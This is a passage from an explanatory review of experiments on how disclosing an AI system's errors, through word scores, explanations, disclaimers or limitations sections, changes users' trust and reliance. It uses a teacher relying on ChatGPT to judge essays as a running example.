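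A more serious problem is that Springer and Whittaker call the coefficient of T an overall negative effect of transparency. In an equation with a VT term, that coefficient measures the effect on users whose V is zero, not on the average user. Based on the published numbers, word scores would make no difference on average if the average V were 1.33. When Springer and Whittaker had 74 other people try both versions of the E-meter, they found no overall difference in trust, and the users split evenly over which version they would rather use again.

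The size of the effect is very uncertain, even for users whose V was zero. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the swapped coefficient and its standard error, ranges from a loss of about half a point to a loss of nearly three.

The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Springer and Whittaker assigned people to a version at random, but they measured how well the program met each person's expectations only afterwards, when the word scores could already have affected that measure. For example, a user who saw that one word had pushed the meter the wrong way might have rewritten the sentence until the meter looked right. She would then count as someone whose expectations the program met, even though she had just watched it make a mistake. Seventeen of the 41 people said they had changed their writing to influence the meter. Adding this to the regression made no significant difference,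 which is somewhat reassuring, but with so few people the check could have missed a real effect.

The second study also can't show how revealed errors affect people who already have a working model. Participants who saw word scores saw them from the first word they typed, so they had no settled theory that the scores could upset. Springer and Whittaker inferred from a low V that the program made sense to a user, but a user can get the result she expected without knowing how the program produced it. The evidence about people who formed a theory before seeing the errors comes from the six students with the button, five of whom gave usable recordings. Participant 8's remark, though memorable, describes one person's experience.

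The equation predicts perceived accuracy, not trust. Most users rated the E-meter moderately trustworthy, but nobody has shown that these ratings cross in the same way as the accuracy ratings. A person could easily come to think a program less accurate and still be just as willing to depend on it for something unimportant.

### Whether the loss of confidence was a mistake

Springer and Whittaker suggest that users pay too much attention to errors, and some of the quotations support this. One user in the *Progressive Disclosure* study had written "isolated" to express the most negative thought in the text, saw the program mark the word as unimportant, and couldn't get past that. But users without this bias could also have produced the crossing lines, for much the same reason that being told the true error rate lowers a satisfied user's estimate of the system and raises a disappointed user's.

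For example, suppose users start with one success and one failure in their tally, like the newcomer in the earlier calculation, and count the gauge's overall rating as four more observations. All four are successes if the rating matches their own view and failures if it doesn't. A contented gauge-only user then estimates the program's accuracy at 5/6, or 83%, and a disappointed one at 1/6, or 17%.

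Now let both of them see 20 highlighted words, of which 12 seem right. The contented user's estimate becomes 17/26, or 65%, and the disappointed user's becomes 13/26, or 50%. The contented user's falls by 18 points, the disappointed user's rises by 33, and neither has reasoned badly. (I.e. the gap between them shrinks from 67 points to 15, which is the compression in the E-meter data.)

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the share of words that seem right. The lines cross whenever that share, here 60%, lies between the two old estimates. If 18 of the 20 words had seemed right, both users would have become more confident, to 88% and 73%, and transparency would have looked like a complete success.

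Contented gauge-only users do seem to have been too confident. The equation puts their rating at 6.99 out of 7, so the word scores could have lowered their opinion a lot but hardly raised it. The gauge's average error was 15.8 points, roughly a whole step on a seven-point scale, so a user with a V of zero had probably been a little lucky.

Some of the confidence was also based on a false belief. Among the people in Springer and Whittaker's larger study who preferred the gauge-only version, 24% said they liked it because it took the whole context of their writing into account. It did not, and both versions used the same calculation. If highlighting had corrected this belief and lowered these users' confidence, their calibration would have improved.

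The two groups may have been rating different things. Users who saw only the gauge could rate only the gauge's accuracy. Users with word scores had also seen dozens of smaller judgments, some of them silly, and Springer and Whittaker intended the accuracy question to cover those as well. These users' lower ratings could be a fair description of everything they saw.

This doesn't prove that the users were reasoning well. The students who objected to the score for "I" at least drew a wrong conclusion from what they knew. To distinguish sensible updating from fixation on errors, researchers would have to ask users to predict how close the gauge would come on their next text, then check the predictions. If users who had seen word scores predicted less accurately than gauge-only users, the scores would have misled them.

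### Students who got the grade they expected

Kizilcec's experiment avoids one of these problems because it recorded people's expectations before they saw any explanation. An incident in a university class inspired the experiment. Some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others, and the students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment. They became upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the adjusted grades.

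The experiment took place in an online course where students wrote an essay, graded it themselves, and had it graded by several classmates. An algorithm combined the classmates' grades and corrected for those who marked too harshly or too generously. Each of 103 students then received a final grade with one of three levels of explanation, chosen at random. The low-transparency group read one sentence saying the grade came from their peers. The medium group read a short account of how the algorithm adjusted for bias. The high group got that account plus the original grades and the adjustment made to each.

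On the same page, students rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. A grade counted as violating expectations if it was more than two points below the student's own.

| Grade received | Low transparency | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
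| About as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| Lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |

When given only a one-sentence explanation, disappointed students rated their trust in the system more than a point lower than satisfied students did. Adding a paragraph about the procedure eliminated this gap, but adding the raw grades as well brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused students, who reported understanding the system less well than those who saw the paragraph without the grades, or may have drawn their attention back to the disappointing grade.

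Contented students showed no reliable change in trust, whatever they read. This matches the dual-process account's prediction but conflicts with the E-meter result for the same group. The finding is more striking because these students probably had a working model that was wrong. According to Kizilcec, most learners believed that a peer grade was a simple average. The medium explanation contradicted that belief and revealed that some classmates graded badly enough to need correcting.

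The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Contented students' average trust was 0.48 points lower with medium transparency than with low, and 0.29 points lower with high. The E-meter result was also lower trust among users with no expectation violation, by 1.4 or 1.7 points on a scale that also spans six points. Each level of transparency had only 30 to 39 students, only some of whom were contented, so a drop of 0.48 could easily be chance, but a real drop of that size could just as easily fail to reach significance.

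The two experiments also differed in how hard the information was to ignore. E-meter users watched words change colour in their own sentences as they typed, while a student who was happy with her grade could glance at a paragraph about statistics and move on. She may not have absorbed that the algorithm didn't work as she thought. If so, a contented ChatGPT user who scrolls past a limitations section will behave more like the student, and her trust won't change because she hasn't taken in the disclosure.

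For disappointed users, too, the content of the details seems to matter more than their number. Word scores could show an E-meter user that the program was at least designed to do something sensible, while the raw grades showed a disappointed student that her classmates really had thought little of her essay.

### Surprises from a dating site

The researchers in both experiments had to work with the expectations people already had. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) created the expectations themselves in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*. They built a fictitious dating site and invited 227 single people in the United States to answer questions about themselves and the partners they wanted. According to Penn State's account, the site then announced that it normally generates five "Top Picks". Participants received two, five or ten, along with a detailed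 explanation of the matching algorithm, a concise one, or none.

Sun and colleagues found that detailed explanations increased trust and perceived understanding when the site gave people more or fewer matches than the five it had promised. When it delivered exactly five, a concise explanation worked better. People seem to want more detail after any surprise, even one that most would consider good news.

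That fits the E-meter result in one respect, since satisfied users did better with less detail. It doesn't show that an explanation harmed them compared with having none. According to Penn State's press release, participants who got the five they were promised trusted the site without needing an explanation, which is closer to Kizilcec's finding.

Assigning expectations at random makes it much safer to conclude that they caused the different reactions. But one sentence on an unfamiliar website creates a very shallow expectation. The sentence was about how many matches would appear, not how good they would be, and participants never went on a date that would have let them judge the quality. The explanations described how the algorithm worked without admitting any weakness in it. The experiment is useful evidence about when people welcome an explanation, but it doesn't show how people who have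 trusted a system for a year react when a flaw in it is published.

### A faulty score for job applicants

If errors lower trust because they violate expectations, people who aren't surprised by an error should go on trusting the system. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 218 people who each judged six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV alongside an algorithm's score for the applicant's suitability, then gave their own score from 0 to 100. The algorithm's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

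After each applicant, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the algorithm and whether it had returned a value they expected. Average trust was 2.97 for accurate scores and 2.53 for inaccurate ones. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this difference was explained by expectation violation, meaning how unexpected participants found the score. Accurate scores lowered expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each extra point of violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.45, about equal to the whole difference in trust. After the analysis accounted for expectation violation, accuracy made no further difference.

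People's own scores were on average 14.7 points away from the algorithm's when it was accurate and 26.9 points away when it was inaccurate. Expectation violation accounted for only about 43% of that difference. Hunsicker and colleagues suspect that the algorithm's score acted as an anchor, pulling people's scores towards it even when it looked wrong to them. A teacher could similarly distrust a verdict that an essay is "80% likely" to be machine-written and still let that figure influence her marking.

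The evidence that surprise is the cause is weaker than the figures suggest. The researchers varied accuracy but only measured surprise, using a single question asked at about the same time as the question about trust. Someone who disagrees with a score will probably say both that she didn't expect it and that she doesn't trust it, so the two answers may reflect one opinion. The researchers also didn't ask what people expected before they began. Their preregistered plan treated the algorithm's perceived competence as the link between accuracy and trust, and they gave that role to surprise while writing the paper.

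Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features of the CV, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was inaccurate, the bars were wrong too. In one case, the chart showed an applicant's final grade sharply lowering her score, although her CV showed the grade was above average. The researchers hoped participants would compare the chart with the CV, notice the contradiction and reject the score.

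Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, and they also said they understood the algorithm better. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. The error was visible, as it had been in the E-meter, but here displaying it made the system more persuasive.

One likely reason is that E-meter users knew how they had felt, so they could spot a wrongly coloured word immediately, without checking anything. The hiring participants had to find the relevant line in a CV, and about 60% of them had no experience of selecting applicants. Showing people an error won't lower their trust unless they can recognise it as one. If ChatGPT gave the teacher a list of "suspicious" phrases along with its verdict on an essay, she would be in the same position as the hiring participants, and the list might well convince her.

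A limitations section is different because it tells the reader directly that something is wrong. If OpenAI has already told the teacher that such verdicts are unreliable, she doesn't have to spot the error in an essay, but she also doesn't see it happen. Every participant in the mood and hiring experiments was looking at a particular output when the error appeared, and most had known the system for less than 15 minutes. None of them read a general statement about mistakes the system makes with other people.

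### What users of current systems already know

Experiments with newer AI systems also suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on what a person knows beforehand. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, written explanations misled people without AI experience 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. But bar charts still misled the experienced group 59.0% of the time.

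How well users know the subject also matters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) groups users of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by how well they knew the problem. Those who knew it well could check the answer without help. For people who had some familiarity but weren't confident of solving it, a summary of the model's reasoning was the worst of the explanations tested. This group did best, and trusted wrong answers least, when they saw points both for and against the answer.

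So an explanation attached to a lesson plan would probably do the teacher little harm. But when the AI system judges an essay, she most needs to see the reasons its verdict might be wrong.

Few of these participants had used the system they were judging for long. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a more relevant survey, which asked people who used language models how hallucinations had affected their trust. Of those who answered, 49% said their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Respondents were recalling their own reactions, perhaps inaccurately, and people who had given up on the systems entirely were less likely to take part. Even so, the answers varied too much for either belief perseverance or a sharp collapse in trust to describe everyone.

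Many respondents said their trust depended on the task. One said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in fields they knew nothing about. Such a person can learn of a new flaw without much shock, because they already expect errors of that kind and have decided where those errors would matter.

Some people who reported a significant loss of trust hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. The researchers think these people probably lost their trust while filling in the survey.

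## Written warnings compared with users' own experience

Someone reading a limitations section has to work out whether a fault that the developer found in testing, or in other people's conversations, affects the answer she was given. Experiments suggest that general written warnings have very little effect and that specific ones may have more. Users' own experience often has a larger effect, but mainly when they can find out whether the system was right.

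### A weakness disclosed before first use

The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues comes closest to a test of a limitations section, because one group read about a specific weakness of the system before using it. All 418 participants first learned how to read the display and roughly how accurate the system was overall. For each photograph, the system displayed a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score showing how closely the image resembled its training images, and a coloured map of the areas that influenced the result.

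The researchers then randomly gave each person one of five introductions. The shortest had no examples. Three others had two examples each: two confident readings, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth had one of each plus the warning that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating it, could greatly change the reading.

Everyone then rated how much they trusted each of 15 readings and filled in a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy won a £1.50 bonus, which rewarded careful attention without rewarding high or low trust. The table shows the average for each introduction, estimated by the researchers' statistical models and rescaled to a 0–100 scale.

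| Introduction | Trust in individual readings | General trust questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| Two confident examples | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| Two unconfident examples | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| One of each | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| One of each, plus the warning | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The people who read about the weakness trusted individual readings the most. Their trust ratings were 6.3 points higher than those of the group with no examples, and 5.7 points higher after the researchers adjusted for background differences. They also thought the readings were more accurate. Disclosing a weakness can raise trust, but this comparison is poor evidence of that because the warned group had seen two examples that the other group hadn't.

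The fairer comparison is with people who saw the same two examples without the warning. The warned group's trust was 1.9 points higher, which could easily be chance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 3 points lower to 7 points higher, so the warning almost certainly didn't cause trust to collapse.

The participants hadn't skipped the warning. On two questions that checked whether they had taken it in, the warned group scored 3.99 out of 5, while everyone else averaged 3.40. A more likely explanation is that the warning was hard to use. Participants looked at fixed images and couldn't rotate one to see whether the score changed, so they couldn't tell which of the 15 readings the weakness had affected.

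Trust also didn't differ significantly between people who saw confident examples and those who saw unconfident ones, though the unconfident group trusted the system slightly more. On the general questionnaire, where adjustment removed the differences between introductions, people's inclination to trust AI systems before the experiment was the only background measure that significantly predicted their answers. Together, the background measures and the cases people saw accounted for about 17% of the variation in general trust, compared with about 2% for the introductions.

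### Whether the cases mattered more than the words

Ventura and colleagues also tested how much the cases themselves mattered. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 readings, which differed in their mix of correct and incorrect readings. The table shows how much of the variation between participants the set explained, and how much more the introduction explained.

| What the researchers measured | Set of cases | Introduction |
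|---|---|---|
| Trust in individual readings | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| General trust questionnaire | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Calibration of trust in individual readings | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Calibration of general trust | 12.4% | 1.5% |

The researchers conclude that what people experience matters more than what they read beforehand. The last two rows seem to support this strongly, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers calculated calibration. They compared each person's trust with the system's performance, and most of their measures used its performance on the cases that person had seen.

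Imagined users who rate their trust at 70% whatever they see can illustrate the problem. If the system was right on 10 of 15 cases in one set and 13 of 15 in another, their trust will differ from its accuracy by about 3 percentage points in the first group and 17 in the second. The set of cases will then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody noticed a difference between the sets. The first two rows don't have this problem. They show that the cases and the introduction had similar effects on trust in individual readings, and that neither significantly affected general trust.

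Participants also never learned which readings were correct. They saw a series of scores and maps, and had only a short lesson on recognising melanoma to judge them by. So it isn't surprising that the researchers found no sign of calibration improving over the 15 cases.

Other experiments make this comparison more directly by telling people how accurate a system is and then letting them watch it succeed or fail. Ventura and colleagues summarize this work and report that the accuracy people observe often affects their trust in the system and their reliance on it more than the accuracy they read about. However, people can observe accuracy only if they know the right answers.

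### Disclaimers on chatbots

A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" contains much less information than the warning about skin photographs. A satisfied user who thinks ChatGPT is right 95% of the time already believes it makes mistakes, so the disclaimer gives her no reason to change her estimate. If it affects her at all, it will probably remind her to check ChatGPT's answers.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies relevant to how people deal with AI errors while doing a task. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only two examined scepticism. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed, although they are among the easiest for a company to add.

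In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Some saw the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning and others saw no warning. The warning made no significant difference to how much of ChatGPT's advice they took. This result concerns reliance, so it doesn't show whether the warning lowered the students' trust in ChatGPT.

In an experiment also covered by the review, Spearing and colleagues warned people that AI is an unreliable source before showing them AI-generated misinformation. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims on their reasoning. As in the warehouse-fire studies, people could accept that a source was unreliable and still use what it had told them.

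In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a more persistent reminder in a real university course in spring 2024. In the study, 199 computer science students in Canada completed an assignment about databases with access to a tutor built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time. For about half of them, the tutor ended every reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. Students answered the first question alone, then consulted the tutor and could change their answer.

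The tutor turned out to be bad at this question. After consulting it, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. The effects of the reminder were as follows:

- **Trust:** Students with and without the reminder didn't differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the tutor.
- **Reliance:** Students who saw the reminder lost 0.05 marks and the others lost 0.14, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). They also changed slightly fewer of their answers, but that difference could easily be chance.
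- **Questions to the tutor:** Students who saw the reminder wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22. This difference was significant.

Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as an easy way to reduce overreliance. The evidence that they work is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that a disclaimer acts as a reminder. The students already knew that chatbots make mistakes, and at the start they rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7. There was little excess trust for the reminder to correct, but it may still have made them a little more careful.

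Warnings can make people more careful without making them better at judging when to rely on an AI system. In a later experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, Bo and colleagues had 400 people solve logic problems and estimate quantities from pictures with a chatbot's advice. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting the most uncertain words in the advice, and giving advice that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment. But people generally didn't get better at telling good advice from bad, and in some groups they became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on it.

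Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a disclaimer leads a user to reject a fifth of them at random. On average, she would reject 2 wrong answers and 18 right ones. To do better, she has to know where the errors are likely to be.

More specific descriptions of a system's flaws can help. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments in which Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people about the situations where an AI system tended to fail. These people caught more errors and relied on the system more appropriately in all three fields tested. This is the best evidence in the review that a well-written limitations section helps, but there isn't much of it. None of the reviewed studies gave people the same warning for both risky and safe types of question to see whether they would treat the two differently.

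### An assistant that was always wrong

Users might still learn from an assistant's mistakes if written warnings are weak. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 tricky two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", usually an OpenAI language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

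In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed the participant's mind. They had also given everyone a general warning that the advisor "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically.

Participants in the first experiment (123 students) learned the right answer after each conversation, while those in the second (128 students) didn't. In both, the fifth conversation was about a question they had felt unsure of. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive this feedback or not, and its last conversation was about a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Some of these students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The fourth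 experiment compared an AI advisor with a human one. In it, 263 people made the decisions, and everyone received feedback.

The table shows how often the advisor changed people's minds in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, unsure participants | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
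| 3, confident participants | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, confident participants | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3, one-line hints | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, one-line hints | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4, AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People learned to rely much less on a bad AI advisor when they got feedback. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, the advisor that had been wrong was slightly more persuasive, though that difference could be chance.

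The design made errors unusually hard to notice, so this result doesn't show that people are generally bad at noticing them. Both the always-right and the always-wrong advisor agreed with two of the participant's four answers and disagreed with the other two. The always-right advisor disputed the answers she had got wrong, and the always-wrong advisor disputed the ones she had got right. But the researchers had chosen questions on which she felt very sure of all four answers, so the two advisors seemed about equally accurate to her. She could have identified the bad one only by the quality of its arguments.

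In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own and 48% of the false ones. They rejected many of the false answers but didn't become more wary of the advisor. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to decide that the advisor is unreliable.

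The teacher gets feedback on ChatGPT's lesson plans but hardly any on its verdicts on essays, where she is in much the same position as these students. This evidence suggests she would learn very little from another year of verdicts about how reliable they are.

Knowing a subject may not protect users much. Across the first three experiments, students who rated themselves more expert in a subject gave more accurate initial answers but were no harder to persuade of a different answer. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

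Students' opinions of the advisor also didn't match how often they followed it. In the first experiment, 61% of the students with the always-wrong advisor followed it on the last question, but in a survey afterwards the group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, students judged afterwards that the always-wrong advisor had made more errors than the always-right one, but they had followed both about equally often. If OpenAI disclosed a flaw and then found in a survey that users trusted its system less, it couldn't assume that users were checking more answers.

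The effects may be smaller in ordinary use. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and conversations in the first experiment lasted about a minute on average. The advisor also had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, even when it was wrong, while a normal chatbot may withdraw a wrong answer when a user objects.

The feedback that made such a difference was only a written message. Participants didn't work out the right answer themselves and had to rely on the researchers for it. So people can learn from a written statement that a system has made a mistake. But this message had advantages that a disclaimer or limitations section lacks, because it was about an answer participants had just received and it arrived before they asked the next question.

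### First impressions

Trust in the AI advisor was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin cautiously and gain trust as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, people sided with the advisor in 83% of its first disagreements, before it had any record. After it had given four correct answers, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise. People who try a new chatbot in 2026 have usually used others like it, and their trust seems to start well above the 50% used for the newcomer in the earlier calculation.

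The effect of users' own experience depends partly on the order in which they encounter a system's strengths and weaknesses. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked 110 students to check whether a kitchen was following nine rules, using a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for ingredients and actions. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others poorly, such as pineapples. All the students checked the same nine rules, but some began with rules the tool was good at checking and others with rules it was bad at checking.

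Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about whether the kitchen was following the rules, apparently because they kept accepting the tool's results when they shouldn't have. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. The order explained about 6% of the variation in each case.

Some students also saw an explanation of why the tool had classified each video as it had. The explanations made them more confident that they could predict the tool's behaviour, but didn't make their predictions more accurate. Students predicted correctly about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing.

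The teacher's year with ChatGPT resembles the strengths-first order, because she started with lesson plans, which went well, and only later asked about essays. The experiment suggests that she will be too ready to accept ChatGPT's verdicts on them, and a disclosure has to overcome that. If reading about every flaw on her first day had put her off using ChatGPT for lesson plans, it could have made her too ready to reject its verdicts.

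A late error may also do less to change a user's settled view of a system. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment in which early errors lastingly reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors reduced it only temporarily. If a disclosure has the same effect as a late error, long-standing users might be careful for a few days and then return to their old habits. However, participants in that experiment did not read about errors, and the later errors came late in a single session, not after long use.

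### What an introduction can do

First impressions can also come from text. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025), 42 students did a practice job interview and later received ratings and advice that they believed came from an AI system. Trained researchers had actually produced both by hand, using the same method for everyone. Half of the students first read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta had built an advanced model and trained it on 63 million news articles.

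Students who read about the advanced model agreed more with its ratings and advice. They were also more likely to move their earlier ratings towards the system's, and more willing to use the advice in future interviews. But they didn't report significantly more trust in the system (p = 0.27). With only 21 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust.

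The small sample is also a reason to be cautious about the positive results. Chu and colleagues compared the groups on six measures, and with that many comparisons, one may be significant by chance. After a standard correction (dividing the usual 5% threshold by six), two of the four significant results remain: agreement with the system's ratings and the shift in the students' own ratings. Both measure what the students did with the output, so they are more informative here than a general statement of approval.

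So a short description can affect reliance, while the warning about skin photographs had no detectable effect of its own. The descriptions probably had more influence because students had to read them carefully to pass a quiz before continuing, they had never used the system, and there was no objectively correct score for how anxious someone had sounded in an interview. With so little other information, it made sense to consider who had built the model.

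None of this applies to an existing user reading a system card. She doesn't have to take a quiz, and she has other evidence. If she has seen an impressive description of the system, perhaps in an advertisement, it has also had a year to influence how she reads the system's answers. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies that publish disclaimers usually advertise the same products as reliable.

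### Five confident mistakes

Mistakes that people see and recognize have a much clearer effect on trust than warnings do. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured this effect with a betting game of 60 questions. For each one, participants saw the question, an AI system's answer, and the system's confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they were correct. The researchers invented both the questions and the AI system, so participants couldn't look up the answers and the percentage was the only useful clue.

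For one group, the confidence percentage was a good guide throughout. For another, the system gave five wrong answers with high confidence, on questions 11 to 15, and then went back to normal for the remaining 45. The second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first, and its bets hadn't recovered by the end of the game.

This caution was reasonable at first, because people had learned that the percentage could badly mislead them and couldn't know that it wouldn't happen again. By the last 20 questions, the caution was costing them money. They judged the answers correctly 90% of the time, close to the 92% in the group that had seen no misleading percentages, but bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with that group's 6.8. Since each cent bet could win or lose the same amount, someone who is right 90% of the time should on average gain from betting more.

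The expectation-violation account predicts this kind of overreaction. The errors were especially damaging because the system had seemed sure of itself. Bets fell much less when it gave right answers with low confidence. A single confident error lowered bets by about half a cent, which wasn't statistically significant.

The losses also spread from one subject to another. In a further experiment, the game mixed trivia with mathematics, and the system made confident errors in only one of them. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents, a little over half as much, in the other.

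If disclosures worked the same way, learning that ChatGPT can't identify AI-written essays would also make the teacher trust its lesson plans less. The effect would probably be smaller, though. The players had seen only ten questions before the errors began, while she has used its lesson plans for a year and knows how most of them turned out. She would also just be reading about the errors, whereas the players lost money on one after another in a game that lasted less than seven minutes on average.

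Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of a player's bet as a stand-in for trust. This is reasonable in this game, but bet size isn't quite the same as willingness to depend on an AI system. A player could bet the full 10 cents that an answer was wrong, so a low bet was a sign of doubt about her own judgment as well as about the system.

### Newcomers and long-standing users

Almost everyone in these experiments was new to the system they judged. The table shows how little time they had to learn how it worked.

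| Study | Participants | Experience with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ventura and colleagues | 418 UK adults | New to it, and mostly unfamiliar with similar tools; the whole study took about 34 minutes |
| Bo and colleagues | 199 computer science students | Familiar with chatbots but new to this tutor; one assignment |
| Jones and colleagues | 671 students and 263 online participants | New to the advisor; five short conversations |
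| Nourani and colleagues | 110 students | New to the tool; about 20 minutes |
| Chu and colleagues | 42 students | New to the system; one session reviewing its output |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Paid online participants | New to the system; about 7 minutes |

The medical students in the disclaimer trial used ChatGPT itself, and some had probably used it before. The trial compared students who saw a warning with students who didn't, but neither it nor any of the experiments in the table compared experienced users with beginners.

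The Canadian students provide the closest evidence on the effect of experience. Most knew chatbots well, and 33 compared the tutor with ChatGPT without being asked to. Most of those 33 preferred ChatGPT, although the tutor also ran on an OpenAI model. They were judging the new system by what they had learned from using another, so even people new to a particular chatbot may already have expectations that affect how they respond to a disclosure.

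Newcomers may react more or less strongly than existing users, depending on the disclosure. A general error rate should affect a newcomer's trust more, as in the earlier calculation. If "ChatGPT can make mistakes" has little effect on people with a few minutes' experience, it is unlikely to have much effect on someone who has used the product for a year.

Disclosing a specific flaw could lower trust more among existing users than among newcomers. A newcomer who has never asked a chatbot who wrote an essay may have no opinion to revise when she reads that it can't tell. A teacher who has been acting on a chatbot's answers learns from the same warning that she was wrong to rely on them and may have accused a pupil unfairly.

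## Why admitting a flaw can raise trust

Several lines of research have found that people sometimes trust a source more after learning about its faults, either because they now know what causes the faults or because they respect the source for admitting them. The extra trust isn't always deserved. These findings differ from the experiments so far, which might suggest that a company can only lose trust by admitting a flaw, even if it usually doesn't lose much.

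### Errors with a known cause

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with an automated aid giving its own answer. Across three studies, the students initially assumed that the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased both their trust and their reliance on the aid, even when that trust was unwarranted.

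Some of this rise in trust is reasonable. Suppose an aid is wrong on 10 of 100 slides, and all ten mistakes are among the 20 slides with deep shadows, where a tree can look like a person. A user who knows only the overall error rate should be 90% confident in each verdict. Once she learns about the shadows, she should be fully confident in the verdicts on the other 80 slides and 50% confident in those on the 20 with shadows. Her average confidence is still 90%, but she now knows which verdicts to check. If seeing the mistakes had lowered her confidence to 70%, learning about the shadows gives her good reason to raise it.

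But users can't tell from the cause of an error how common it is. Shadows could fool an aid that is wrong on 5% of slides or on 40%, and the explanation would sound equally convincing in both cases. Experiments with similar aids have found that people lose trust when an aid fails on easy targets they could have spotted themselves. An explanation may make such failures seem less stupid even though they happen just as often.

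The teacher could react the same way. If a few odd verdicts on essays had made her doubt ChatGPT in general, learning that it has trouble specifically with judging who wrote a text could reasonably restore her trust in its lesson plans. But she shouldn't conclude that essays are the only thing it gets wrong.

### A model that reports its weak spots

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested an AI system that reported where it was weak. They asked 272 people in the United States to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and type of job. One group worked alone. The other four received suggestions from an AI model that was right about 80% of the time, with different amounts of information about its accuracy:

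| Information about the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI suggestions at all | 78.0% |
| Suggestions only | 79.0% |
| Told at the start that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its confidence in each suggestion | 82.5% |
| Its accuracy for similar people, plus the 80% figure | 81.5% |

The figures for similar people came from a second model that the researchers trained to predict the first one's mistakes. A participant might read that the AI was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for people like this one. Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people who worked alone.

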